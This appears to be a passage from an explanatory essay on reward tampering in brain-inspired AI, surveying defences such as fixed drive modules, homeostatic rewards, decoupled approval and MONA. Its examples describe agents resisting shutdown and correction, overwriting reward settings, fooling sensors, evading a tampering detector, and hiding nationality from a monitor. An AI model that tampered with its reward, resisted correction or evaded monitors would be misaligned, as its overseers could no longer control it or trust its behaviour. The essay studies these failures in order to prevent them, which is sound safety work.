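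The robot also has more reason to protect itself if it plans further ahead. Suppose it receives a false reward of 1 at every step, and there is a 1% chance per step that someone will notice and switch it off. With a discount factor of 0.9, its expected total is about 9.2, compared with 10 if it were safe, so it would give up less than one step's reward to remove the danger. With a discount factor of 0.999, the totals are about 91 and 1,000, so it would give up a reward of up to about 909.

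In *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, Redwood Research is fairly optimistic about the most short-sighted systems. A typical reward-seeker cares only about the reward for what it is doing now, so separate copies have no common goal to conspire for, and many could be satisfied with little. Redwood still thinks these systems could cause some of the same disasters as systems that scheme over the long term, and that wildly superhuman ones would pose an enormous risk of humans losing control.

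Cohen and colleagues describe that extreme. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, they conclude that a sufficiently advanced reward maximizer would outcompete people for resources such as energy, leaving none for growing food. An agent that already has the highest possible reward can still use more energy to make that reward more likely to continue. Raising the chance from 99.9% to 99.99% is a small gain, but an agent with no other use for its energy has no reason to forgo it. This requires an agent that plans far ahead and has far more power than any laboratory robot.

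An agent with other drives has something to lose by taking over its reward, and those drives could make it more or less dangerous. If the robot overwrites its total reward, nothing makes it want to recharge, and unless it plans ahead, its battery will run out within hours. If it changes only the reward for smiles, and keeps that at a moderate level, its battery drive still sends it to the dock, so it stays active and competent for much longer. A surviving attachment to its friend could also keep it from hurting people to protect its supply of reward. Engineers who wanted the system to fail harmlessly might therefore prefer the drives that keep it running to fail first, along with the tampered reward.

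A reward-trained model without much foresight would be unlikely to avoid being switched off, since it has never learned from being switched off. But it could learn to avoid engineers by trial and error if it had lost its false reward several times when they restored the settings file.

Neglect and self-protection can also occur together. The woman with the dial stopped looking after herself and her family, but she tampered with her stimulator to get more current and demanded it back when others took it away. A robot might similarly ignore its friend and its work for weeks but still move quickly when someone reached for its power switch.

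## How can the drive module be kept out of the learned model's reach?

In most people, the cortex never takes over its source of reward. One likely reason is that it has limited access to the circuits that compute reward. Engineers could copy that separation and try to improve on it.

### How the brain keeps the two apart

The steering circuits get their own sensory input. *Two subsystems* points out that taste signals go both to the cortex and to a nucleus in the medulla, at the bottom of the brainstem, and that some smell signals seem to have a separate path too. Someone eating a raw potato can imagine that it is an apple, but this doesn't change what the tongue sends to the medulla. Artificial sweetener does change that signal, so it works by the sensor route.

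According to Asterisk, the wiring of the steering circuits changes much less than that of the cortex. A lifetime of learning can change which foods a person expects to taste sweet, but it barely changes what these circuits treat as sweet.

In Byrnes's theory, signals from the body also correct the Thought Assessors, the learned predictors that feed the steering circuits. He thinks circuits in the hypothalamus set off laughter in response to mild signs of danger without a real threat, as when someone tickles a baby. A predictor learns which cortical activity comes before this reaction, and eventually a joke can trigger it. The same process can weaken a response. If the thought of cake leads a predictor to forecast sweetness but no sugar reaches the tongue, the predictor learns to respond less to the thought alone. This mechanism is still a hypothesis, but it may explain why daydreaming about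 cake is less satisfying than eating it. The correction is incomplete, since people can bring themselves to tears by imagining something sad.

Some predictors may also receive only part of what the cortex represents. Rats easily learn to connect a taste with later nausea, or a sound with an electric shock, but they are poor at learning to connect a taste with a shock or a sound with nausea. One explanation is that the circuits that predict nausea get plenty of input about taste and little about sound.

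But the separation has gaps. The prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, sends fibers directly to the hypothalamus and to the midbrain areas that contain dopamine neurons. The mice that earned dopamine with a pattern in their motor cortex needed an artificial link, but the brain has some natural ones. We can't infer from the anatomy alone how much reward a thought can produce through them, but the weak results of neurofeedback suggest it isn't much.

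Drugs can bypass the wiring. Cocaine, for example, blocks the protein that clears dopamine from the gaps between neurons, so the signal becomes stronger and lasts longer whatever the steering circuits have computed. Separate senses and fixed wiring don't protect the signal after it leaves the circuits that calculate it. Engineers therefore have to protect the robot's whole reward path, from the sensors to the place where the learning rule uses the reward.

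No single measure does this:

| Measure | Sensor route | Internal-signal route | Tampering route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed parameters | Open | Partly closed | Partly closed |
| Separate hardware without write access | Open | Open | Mostly closed |
| Sensors that are hard to control | Narrower | Open | Open |
| No reading of internal activity | Open | Closed | Open |
| Reading it through corrected predictors | Open | Narrower | Open |
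| Limits on reward | Less profitable | Less profitable | Open, unless something enforces the limit where reward arrives |

### Parameters that training can't change

The best-known proposal for a fixed drive module comes from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes an agent that uses a learned world model to predict where its plans would lead. A cost module then rates the discomfort of each predicted state s, so a low cost plays the part of a high reward:

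C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s)

IC, the "intrinsic cost", adds up built-in drives such as pain, hunger and the wish for human company, each with a weight u. TC is a trainable critic that forecasts future intrinsic cost, much like a value estimate. LeCun writes that the intrinsic cost must not be changed by learning or outside modification, or the agent could drift toward bad behavior.

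Keeping these parameters fixed prevents training from making the drive module easier to satisfy. The language models that graded their own answers lacked this protection because the same training changed both the answers and the grader. Even with these parameters fixed, the learned parts of LeCun's design can still affect the cost in several ways.

The first is perception. The intrinsic cost module takes its input from a learned perception module, and LeCun's design allows the gradient of the cost to flow back into perception for learning. The gradient gives the direction to change each parameter to lower the cost. Suppose the cost is 1 minus a smile score, and perception gives a blank wall a score of 0.2. If each update raises perception's baseline score by 0.1, the wall scores 1 after eight updates. The fixed module still computes the cost correctly, but perception now detects a smile in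 whatever the robot looks at.

Engineers can block that gradient. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) uses drive modules that read the internal state of a learned world model and compute rewards from it. Training the drive modules can't change the world model, and the part that chooses actions can't use the reward's gradient to learn how to raise the reward. Blocking the gradient from that part matters because a network that has it can raise a decoder's output a lot with small changes to the input. Suppose a decoder adds up 1,000 signals, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and each signal can change by 0.1. Using the gradient, a network can move every signal in the right direction and raise the output by 1. Random changes of the same size typically move the output by only about 0.03, up or down.

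The second way is through the weights, which a "configurator" module adjusts so that the agent can focus on different goals at different times. Suppose hunger adds 8 to the robot's total cost and loneliness adds 2. If the configurator lowers the weight on hunger from 1 to 0.1, the total falls from 10 to 2.8, even though the battery is still nearly empty. Training the configurator to reduce the total cost would encourage this. Designers could instead train it on a total with fixed weights.

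The third is the memory where the intrinsic cost module stores past costs, which the critic learns from. The world model can write to the same memory, so a false entry could train the critic to rate a terrible situation as comfortable. A log that only the cost module can write to would prevent this.

Fixed parameters also preserve mistakes. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes imagines one way to build LeCun's social drives. People would rate video frames from 1 to 10 for things like joy and praise, and engineers would train a network on the ratings, freeze it and put it in the cost module. The AI might then find films of happy people pleasant, start editing its own, and discover that certain strange textures get extremely high scores. Freezing the network would not prevent this, because the AI is searching for inputs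 that the network misjudges.

A frozen module that reads a learned network can also become less accurate over time if the network keeps learning. Activity that stands for a smile this month might stand for a lamp next month. Engineers would then have to freeze part of the cortical model too, or occasionally unfreeze the module.

LeCun has kept the main idea of his proposal. In a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) called for systems that are safe by design rather than by fine-tuning. Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) reports that he left Meta in late 2025 and that his new company, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion to build world models that plan. In his *World Models* slides, LeCun (2026) adds "guardrail" costs at every step of a plan, alongside the cost of failing at the task. These costs develop an older part of the proposal. Meta AI's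 *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* had already listed breaking hard-coded rules as a form of discomfort.

A large enough benefit can outweigh a guardrail that is only a cost. If overwriting the settings file would lower the predicted cost by 1,000, a guardrail cost of 50 won't prevent it. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) recommends separating what a system learns from what engineers enforce, with hard checks that run while the system is operating. A hard check would discard the plan no matter how much it lowered the predicted cost. Both kinds of guardrail still need to detect that the plan involves tampering, which is difficult if the world model doesn't predict the change to the file.

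A more recent blueprint, *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026), proposes a controller called System M that would stay fixed throughout an agent's life. It would receive signals from the body, such as pain and energy level, from built-in detectors for things like faces and heights, and from the learned parts of the system. In response, it would switch learning on and off, direct the flow of data and supply internal rewards. Simulated evolution over millions of lives would design the controller, which could weed out designs that produce addicted agents if the simulations included the relevant temptations. Dupoux and colleagues warn that animals sometimes become addicted or harm themselves because they follow internal signals that no longer suit their surroundings, and that artificial agents might do the same. They suggest that people may need to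 audit the controller and be able to intervene in it, in which case it couldn't be entirely immutable.

### Separate hardware

A parameter that training can't change may still be in a file that the robot can edit. The obvious remedy is to run the drive module on its own chip, with its program in read-only memory and a one-way link that carries the reward out. If the robot then tried to raise the reward for a smile from 1 to 1,000, it would fail because it wouldn't have permission to write to the file.

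The reward also has to be protected after it leaves the chip, so engineers would have to put the learning rule behind the barrier as well. The cortical model could then produce activity and actions but could not edit its own weights.

The module must still accept data from its sensors, and perhaps from a decoder. A badly written program can crash or misbehave when it receives an unexpected message, and attackers often break into computers this way. The module is safer if it accepts only a fixed number of values within a fixed range. If the chip is inside a robot that has arms, its designers also have to consider whether the robot could use tools to tamper with it.

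The main drawback is that the engineers lose easy access too. They will probably get some of the drives wrong, and a module that nobody can change will keep rewarding the poster of the nurse. They could require a physical key for updates, but a capable robot might then try to persuade someone to use it.

LeCun told Fortune that AI agents had gone rogue because of leaky sandboxes, the restricted computing environments meant to contain them (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). If he is right, better barriers would have helped, but laboratories with strong reasons to contain their agents had failed to build them.

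### Sensors that are hard to fool

None of this stops the robot from parking in front of the poster. Preventing that requires giving the drive module sensors that the cortical model can't easily control. Designers could wire the battery gauge straight to the drive module and replace the camera on the robot's head with one on the ceiling that the robot can't reach or turn.

A reward sensor can't be completely independent of the robot, because a robot that could never influence the sensor's readings would never be rewarded for anything it did. The goal is a sensor that is hard to set off except by doing the right thing. The brain's own detectors are a poor model for this. Dupoux and colleagues note that the innate preference for faces comes down to a preference for a dark T shape on a white background. This is good enough for a baby, who can't make such a pattern, but a robot could set off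 a similar detector by drawing the shape on paper.

Several different sensors would be better than one. Suppose a camera, a heat sensor and a microphone each have a 10% chance of mistaking a random object for a person. If their errors are independent, one object in 1,000 fools all three. A robot that explores 1,000 objects will find about one such object on average, and it can keep going back to it. The errors may not be independent either. For example, a television showing a chat show displays faces, gives off heat and plays voices, so it could fool all three sensors.

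More sensors also cost more and reduce privacy, particularly if the robot's friend has to wear one. Even accurate sensors don't help if they measure the wrong thing. Byrnes gives the extreme example of an AI that straps people into beds and keeps them on heroin so that they constantly praise it. The sensors would correctly register people, joy and praise.

### Reading thoughts and checking them

If the drive module reads nothing from the cortical model, the internal-signal route is completely closed, and the daydream at the charging dock earns no reward. But the robot would lose its curiosity drive as well as its decoder for good company. Novelty depends on what the robot has already learned, so a curiosity drive has to use the cortical model's prediction errors or something similar. The drive modules in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* all read the world model's state for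 similar reasons.

Blocking gradients slows the exploit but doesn't prevent it, since a reward-trained model can learn by trial and error which activity produces reward. Engineers could also split the cortical model in two. One part would learn only to predict, and the decoder would read only that part. The other would learn from reward and choose actions. Reward could then never directly strengthen an imagined visitor. This works as long as the second part controls only the wheels. If it can also choose what to remember or imagine, it can choose to imagine the visitor. But if it controls only the wheels, the robot's thinking never learns from reward, and the robot may not think very well.

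The brain apparently solves this by reading thoughts through predictors and correcting those predictors with outside evidence. Suppose the decoder predicts, on a scale from 0 to 1, whether the robot has company, and a badge reader by the dock records whether anyone is there. The first time the robot imagines a visit, it gets a reward of 1. Each time the badge reader detects nobody, the decoder lowers its response to that daydream by a tenth. The next rewards are 0.9 and 0.81, and the total never exceeds 10. If the module checks the badge reader for only one imagined visit in 20, the expected total rises to 200.

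If the decoder can't distinguish a daydream from a real visit, the corrections weaken its response to both. If the robot imagines nine visits for every real one, the forecast settles near 0.1, and the ten together bring a reward of about 1, the same as the real visit would have brought alone. In the long run, the robot gains nothing by repeating the daydream. It could still gain by inventing new ones, since each unfamiliar pattern brings a reward until the decoder learns to ignore it, and a large network can probably produce many such patterns.

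The check has to be independent of the cortical model, but that makes the sensor route a concern again, because the robot might borrow its friend's badge. A badge also shows only that someone is present, not that they are enjoying themselves. The friend could rate a visit now and then, but ratings would be much rarer than badge readings. In general, people can check the decoder less often when it has to recognize something subtler.

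Engineers could also make the decoder's reward depend on circumstances. According to Asterisk, the dopamine neurons that track a songbird's mistakes during practice largely stop doing so when it sings to a mate. The robot's module might similarly use the decoder's output only when the badge reader detected a person. This would end the daydreams at the dock, but the robot could still imagine warmth from whoever was in the room, which would make a bored stranger as rewarding as its friend.

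### Limiting the reward

Engineers can reduce the reward a route yields instead of closing it. The simplest way is to cap the reward for each step and each day, much as doctors set a maximum on a brain stimulator. A daily cap of 100 limits how much reward any shortcut can bring through the module. Once the robot reaches that cap, however, it gains no reward from its friend's company until midnight.

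A homeostatic reward, which pays for returning some quantity to a set point, limits itself in a less arbitrary way. Let x be an energy level and 100 the set point. The reward for one step is the fall in squared distance from the set point:

r(t) = [100 − x(t)]² − [100 − x(t+1)]²

Suppose the robot starts at 60 and takes in energy 20 units at a time:

| Change in level | Squared distance before | Squared distance after | Reward |
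|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 80 | 1,600 | 400 | 1,200 |
| 80 to 100 | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| 100 to 120 | 0 | 400 | −400 |

The first intake is worth three times as much as the second, and the third makes things worse. When the rewards are added up, each squared distance in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last remain. If d is the distance from the set point, then over T steps

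r(0) + r(1) + … + r(T−1) = d(0)² − d(T)²

A square can't be negative, so the total can't exceed d(0)², which here is 1,600. The path doesn't affect the total. If the robot drains its battery from 100 to 60 to earn reward by recharging, it loses 1,600 and then gets 1,600 back. With a constant discount factor below one, the total is still at most d(0)², because each drain comes before the recharge that makes up for it.

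This makes tampering with the sensor much less rewarding. If the robot makes the gauge falsely read 100, it gets 1,600 once, the same as it would for charging. Faking the reading might still be easier than charging, in which case the battery would go flat while the gauge read full.

The limit applies only to rewards that the formula produces, so it does nothing against a robot that overwrites the reward value itself. If the robot can write 1,000,000 into the place where the learning rule reads the reward, it can do so at every step. A second cap at that place would help, but if the cap were 1,600 per step, the robot could write 1,600 every time.

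The formula does make tampering easier to detect. A separate monitor with its own battery gauge can calculate what the rewards should total. If the battery started at 60 and is now at 80, the rewards must add up to exactly 1,200, so a total of 9,000 means something has changed them. The monitor could then suspend learning, provided the robot couldn't write to the monitor too.

Homeostatic rewards also discourage activity. At the set point, every movement brings a loss because it uses energy, so a robot with no other drive would stay on its dock. This kind of reward may suit social contact, since researchers have found circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and increase social behavior on reunion. But inventing a better solar cell has no natural set point. Limiting total reward doesn't guarantee good behavior either, since nearly all of Metoyer's agents failed to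 learn their task even though their shortcut gave little reward.

### Social drives need access to thoughts

A hunger drive is fairly easy to isolate, because a battery gauge can supply all its input. Honesty, loyalty and guilt are much harder to isolate. Byrnes argues in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* that human social and moral drives respond to a crude reading of what a person is thinking, not only to outward behavior.

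A reward based on behavior alone can teach a robot to hide what it does. Suppose a lie earns the robot a reward of 3, and people catch 20% of its lies and impose a penalty of 10. The average reward for a lie is 3 − (0.2 × 10) = 1, so the robot gains by lying. Raising the penalty to 20 lowers the average to −1, but if the robot learns to conceal its lies so that people catch only 10%, the average is 1 again. A module that could recognize the intention to deceive could apply the penalty every time, whether or not people caught the lie.

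However, the robot could then reduce its penalties by planning lies in a form that the decoder doesn't recognize. This is the internal-signal route again, except that the robot learns to suppress a pattern instead of producing one. Outside evidence is a poor remedy because it can't correct the decoder on lies that nobody catches.

Leaving out social drives would avoid the problem, but Byrnes points out that an AI that cares only about hunger, pain and curiosity has reasons to resist human control, since people might fail to recharge it, hurt it or bore it. It might cooperate only while that was useful. He compares this to a sociopath, who has all three drives but isn't kind in return for kindness. He also mentions an innate drive to do what a human supervisor wants, but says nobody knows how to build one.

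A sensible compromise would be to isolate the basic drives completely and let only the social drives read the cortical model, through a few predictors that engineers check often. Engineers could also cap the social reward. If the basic drives can bring up to 8 units of reward a day and the social drives up to 2, the robot can gain no more than 2 a day by imagining kindness, though the same limit applies to actually being kind.

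## Can training remove the motive to interfere?

Isolating the drive module protects it only until the robot finds a way around the barrier. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) don't expect isolation or encryption to hold indefinitely, because a capable enough agent may get past most defenses. They therefore look for ways to build an agent that gains nothing by tampering.

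### Scoring plans with the present module

An ordinary planner adds up the reward it expects to receive under each plan. If a plan includes rewriting the drive module, that reward comes from the rewritten module. The remedy is to predict the state of the world under each plan and score it with the current module. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed it in 2007 for programs that can change their own code.

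If s(t) is the predicted situation at time t and θ(t) is the module's settings at that time, the ordinary planner maximizes the sum of R(s(t); θ(t)). The new planner maximizes the sum of R(s(t); θ(now)). Suppose the robot has two options:

| Plan | Score by the present module | Score by the module in place afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Visit the friend | 10 | 10 |
| Rewrite the module | 0 | 1,000 |

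The ordinary planner uses the right-hand column and rewrites the module, while the new planner uses the middle column and visits its friend. The new planner may correctly predict that the rewritten module would output 1,000, but that number doesn't count toward its score. The score comes from the present module, which gives no reward for being alone in a room with an altered file.

This doesn't solve the problem of the poster of the nurse, because the poster fools the present module. Everitt and colleagues treat false inputs as a separate problem. One remedy they discuss is Hibbard's, in which the agent values what it believes about the world instead of the signals it receives. As with the decoder, the module could misread those beliefs, especially if the network kept learning.

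A planner of this kind may also defend a module that is wrong. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its designers want diamonds in the goal area, but its reward function mistakenly pays for rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also step on squares that flip the settings. The best strategy depends on the type of agent:

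| Agent | Best strategy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reward maximizer | Change the settings to reward both, then collect both |
| Uses its present function and plans for changes to it | Avoid the user and collect rocks |
| Uses its present function and ignores future changes | Pass the user, accept the correction and collect diamonds |

The second agent has the same motive as a robot that locks its settings file because its engineers plan to reward tidying instead of company. A planner that ignores future changes to the file plans as though it would seek company tomorrow whatever the file contained, so it gains nothing by locking the file. It also makes no effort to protect the file from accidents, which seems an acceptable drawback for a laboratory that expects to get some of the drives wrong.

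The weakest assumption in a hybrid is that the module can score situations that haven't happened. A battery gauge measures only the current charge, but engineers could fairly easily write a version of the hunger drive that accepts a predicted battery level. The drive for company is harder to adapt because they trained its decoder on activity during real visits, and it would now have to judge activity while the network imagines a future visit. It might score a plan to daydream about company as highly as a plan to find some.

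The method also covers only planning. If a reward-trained model happens to edit the settings file and receives a reward of 1,000, its learning rule will reinforce the edit, regardless of how the old module would have scored it.

### What salt-deprived rats do

Rats can revalue an outcome when their needs change, without first trying it again. *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) describes an experiment in which a metal lever popped out of the wall with a sound, and a tube then squirted water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. The 12 rats learned to turn away from the lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall. After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic a severe shortage of sodium, a state the rats had never been in.

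The next day, the rats approached the lever the first time it appeared, then sniffed and nibbled it, even though they had not yet tasted salt in their new state. Another lever, which had never predicted anything, still didn't interest them. Once the rats' sodium levels recovered, the salt lever lost much of its appeal.

A learner that relied only on a stored value estimate would have kept avoiding the lever until it tasted the salt again. These rats apparently used the lever to predict salt and then valued the salt by their current need. The brain's response to the taste also depends on that need. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that salt normally lowered the activity of rats' midbrain dopamine neurons below its resting level, but after sodium depletion it produced larger peaks than sugar did.

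The likeness to Everitt's planner is limited, though. The injection changed the rats' bodies but not the innate rule that salt is good when sodium is low. The robot's equivalent would be to find its dock more attractive when its battery runs down. The rats had no way to change the rule, so the experiment can't show how they would have valued changing it.

The effect also seems weaker for actions further from the reward. Byrnes's essay *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024) contrasts it with an experiment by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. Hungry rats learned that a lever gave sugar water and a chain gave food pellets. When the researchers later made them thirsty instead, the rats didn't favor the lever unless they had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty. In a related experiment, rats trained while hungry kept pressing a lever for food when they were full, but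 often didn't bother to open the flap to get the food.

Byrnes suggests that the steering subsystem receives specific forecasts, such as "salt is coming", mainly when the outcome is seconds away, and that the brain judges plans with more steps by a general value learned from experience. If he is right, a brain-like hybrid would use learned value to judge a long plan to edit its settings, and engineers would have to add a step in which the present module scores the plan.

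Engineers may be able to run the real reward calculation on hypothetical situations. In *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, an older essay he has since marked as deprecated, Byrnes doubts that a brain could do this, since the calculation depends on hormones, thousands of pain receptors and several brain regions. A drive module made of software is much easier to copy and query.

### Treating reward as evidence

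*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proposes an agent that uses reward to find out what people want. The agent starts with a set of hypotheses about what people want, each of which is a utility function that assigns a value to every state of the world. It treats reward as evidence about which hypothesis is true, and tries to bring about states that are valuable under the true one.

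This isn't enough, because an agent can manufacture evidence. Everitt and Hutter give the example of a chess player that is unsure what its designers want. It assigns a 2/3 chance to losing being worth −1 and a 1/3 chance to losing being worth 1. A neutral result is worth 0 either way. The agent could lose on purpose and rig its sensor to report a reward of 1. It would then believe that losing is good, so it values the plan at 1 and prefers it to a neutral result. Everitt and Hutter prove that, without a further constraint, such an agent values every action exactly as a reward maximizer does.

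The constraint compares two of the agent's beliefs. B(r|s) is the probability that it will observe reward r in state s. C(r|s) is the probability that r is the true value of s, which it gets by adding up the probabilities of all the hypotheses that give s that value. The agent may take an action only if

B(r|s) = C(r|s)

for every reward r and every state s that the action might lead to. With a rigged sensor, the agent is certain to observe a 1 after losing, but it thinks there is only a 1/3 chance that losing is really worth 1. The two don't match, so the constraint rules out the plan. Losing with an honest sensor is allowed, but its expected value is (2/3 × −1) + (1/3 × 1) = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral result.

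The constraint still lets the agent learn from what it observes. Deciding to look in a fridge shouldn't change a person's belief about whether it contains milk, but seeing the milk should. Rigging a sensor is like holding a picture of milk in front of one's own eyes. The constraint also means designers don't have to list every form of tampering in advance.

Everitt and Hutter tested the idea in a toy world with 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four sensor conditions: accurate, inverted, stuck at −3 or stuck at 3. A reward maximizer always chose a state where the sensor was stuck at 3. The constrained agent first calibrated its beliefs on two states where the researchers knew the sensor was accurate. Under most settings, its constraint then permitted only states with an accurate sensor. Each agent took one action and received one reward, and Everitt and Hutter left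 longer sequences as an open problem.

They also assume that the reward is correct unless the agent deliberately interferes with it. This is the assumption a hybrid is most likely to break, because a drive module makes mistakes even without interference. If the robot happened to stop at the poster and received a reward for company, it would count this as evidence that people want it to look at posters. A more practical obstacle is that a network trained to predict brain activity doesn't come with a list of utility functions and their probabilities, so engineers would have to build one and connect it to whatever the network represents.

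### Feedback on an action the robot didn't take

In ordinary reward learning, an agent can learn to tamper because the corrupted feedback reinforces the action that corrupted it. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) break this link in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. Their agents learn from approval, a rating of an action that accounts for its later effects. The agent therefore only has to choose the action with the highest current rating, which amounts to setting the discount factor γ to zero.

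At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same set of probabilities. It carries out one and submits the other for a rating, and it learns only about the submitted action. Suppose the agent is a robot that is equally likely to tidy up, which deserves a rating of 1, or edit its settings, which deserves 0. Carrying out an edit adds 10 to the next rating.

| Feedback | Average rating for tidying | Average rating for editing |
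|---|---|---|
| On the action taken | 1 | 10 |
| On a separately drawn action | 6 | 5 |

With decoupling, the robot edits its settings half the time, whichever action it submits. The extra 10 therefore raises both averages by 5, and tidying keeps the lead of 1 that it has without the extra 10.

Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples. The world stored each piece of feedback as the distance between two blocks, which agents could push or throw. An episode counted as tampering if the feedback an agent observed ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

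| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average score on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward that the agent couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row suggests that the remaining 6% was mostly accidental. With a different learning algorithm, decoupling cut tampering from 26% to 12%. Most of the improvement over ordinary reward came from approval and the short horizon rather than decoupling. Agents trained on approval of their own actions no longer went looking for the blocks, but still used any they came across.

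Penalizing tampering can fail if the agent learns to evade the detector. When Uesato and colleagues tested the detector on an ordinary agent, it stopped 98% of episodes. An agent trained against the detector learned to spin between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

These results are encouraging, but the approval came from a network that had already learned the task from the true rewards. Human ratings would be slower and less accurate. Uesato and colleagues' proof also assumes that tampering changes all ratings by the same amount, which is unlikely in a hybrid because the robot's settings file has a separate entry for each drive. Raising the reward for a smile from 1 to 1,000 would inflate only the ratings of plans that involve smiles, so the robot could learn to seek out posters. An edit that raised only the rating of editing itself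 would be worse. If it added 10, editing would average 5 and tidying 1, even with decoupling.

### Rewarding one step at a time

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) later developed the short horizon into a method called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. They train an agent to maximize only the immediate reward for each step plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The agent may still carry out long plans, but it learns them from the overseer's predictions rather than from their outcomes.

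Suppose the robot has to find the settings file, open it, change a number and save it, and receives a reward of 1,000 for the last step. With γ at 0.9, ordinary learning eventually assigns the first step a value of 0.9³ × 1,000 = 729. With MONA, the first step earns only its own reward plus the overseer's approval. An overseer who sees no reason for the robot to look for the file will give that step little approval, even without suspecting tampering.

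Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reward learning in three settings:

- An agent on a grid had to push one of two blocks into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it saw a block go in. Ordinary learning found that the agent could block the camera with one block and then push in both for double the reward. With MONA, the agent pushed in one block and left the camera alone.
- A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary learning produced tests that were correct but too easy. MONA earned a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests.
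- A language model summarized loan applications without mentioning nationality, and then decided on each loan from the summary. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. Ordinary learning slipped nationality past a monitor by making some summaries sound more negative. Changing the applicant's nationality made no difference to the decisions of the model trained with MONA.

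MONA doesn't prevent shortcuts that take a single step. A robot already standing beside the poster is rewarded immediately for turning to face it, and a daydream that sets off the decoder is also rewarded immediately. The method therefore helps mainly with tampering, but it doesn't prevent the final step. A robot that found the settings file already open could still learn to change it.

The method also loses its protection if the approval depends on what actually happens. When Farquhar and colleagues approved each summary in the loan setting according to the decision a frozen model then made from it, the trained model learned to hint at nationality again. This is a serious problem for a hybrid, because its drive module exists to report what happened, such as whether the battery charged, and so can't also serve as the overseer.

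People can't rate several decisions a second, so engineers would probably train a network to imitate their ratings, and the robot could learn to do whatever that network overrates. The engineers would also give up much of the brain-like learning. With γ at zero, the reward prediction error becomes r − V(now), and the corridor outside the friend's office has no value unless the overseer approves of walking down it. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA will miss good strategies that its overseers don't understand.

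### Freezing the weights and delaying access

A simpler method is to train the robot behind a barrier and then freeze its weights. If it later edits the settings file by accident, the false reward can't reinforce that behavior, so a second edit is no more likely than the first. An engineer could restore the file and keep using the robot.

Freezing the weights doesn't remove motives the robot already has, so it won't stop a planner from interfering. It also relies on all learning happening in the weights. That is doubtful for a cortical model, which might adapt to a false reward through changes in its activity, as the frozen networks of Blanco-Pozo and colleagues adapted to new reward odds.

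Most laboratories would also want to update the robot occasionally. If they retrained it on its own logs, including the false rewards, they would reinforce every edit it had made while frozen. They could avoid this by storing the raw sensor data and recalculating all the rewards with a clean copy of the module.

Delaying access relies on blocking. Engineers would keep the module out of reach until the robot reliably pursued what they wanted. The weakest assumption is that the robot will never try the shortcut once it can, since a single contact was enough to defeat blocking in the money example.

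Even if the method works, a robot with well-established motives might resist correction, as the rock-collecting agent did, so a laboratory should be sure the motives are right before letting them settle. Freezing the weights just before granting access would guard against a lucky edit, but it would also preserve any mistakes.

### An experiment with a reachable module

Researchers could compare most of these methods in a small hybrid whose drive module they deliberately leave open to tampering. They could train a network on the recordings of wheel-turning mice, then let it control an agent on a grid. Everitt and colleagues have published code for suitable grids, as have Farquhar and colleagues. The drive module could reward the agent for keeping its water and sodium near set points. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*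 describes a roughly similar agent that combines reward learning with a drive that tracks departures from a healthy state.

The experiment would vary three things:

| Factor | Versions |
|---|---|
| Route | A square that falsifies the water sensor; a decoder that reads the network's activity; a four-step sequence that rewrites the reward settings |
| Timing | Access from the start; access once the agent does its task reliably; the same, with frozen weights |
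| Learning rule | Ordinary reward learning; planning by predicted reward; planning by the present module; decoupled approval; MONA |

That makes 45 combinations, or 90 if researchers repeat them with a network of the same size that never saw a brain recording. Twenty runs of each of the 90 would total 1,800, which is practical on a small grid. Researchers couldn't include value reinforcement learning until someone extends it to more than one action.

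An untouched copy of the drive module should score every run, since the agent's own reward may be false. Researchers would also need a dummy version of each shortcut that has no effect on reward, to measure how often agents use it by accident. In some late-access runs, researchers could steer the agent through the real shortcut once. If blocking works as Byrnes expects, these agents should mostly ignore the shortcut beforehand and return to it often afterwards.

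The other methods also yield predictions. Planning by the present module should stop agents from rewriting the settings but not from falsifying the water sensor. MONA should prevent the four-step sequence but not a one-step version. If agents did the reverse, that would be evidence against both the explanation and the method.

Researchers could repeat the salt experiment with the same hybrid. They would teach it that a cue leads to unpleasantly salty water, lower its sodium for the first time, and see whether it approaches the cue before tasting anything. If it does, they could add steps between the cue and the salt until the effect disappears. This would show how far ahead the hybrid's current drives influence its plans.

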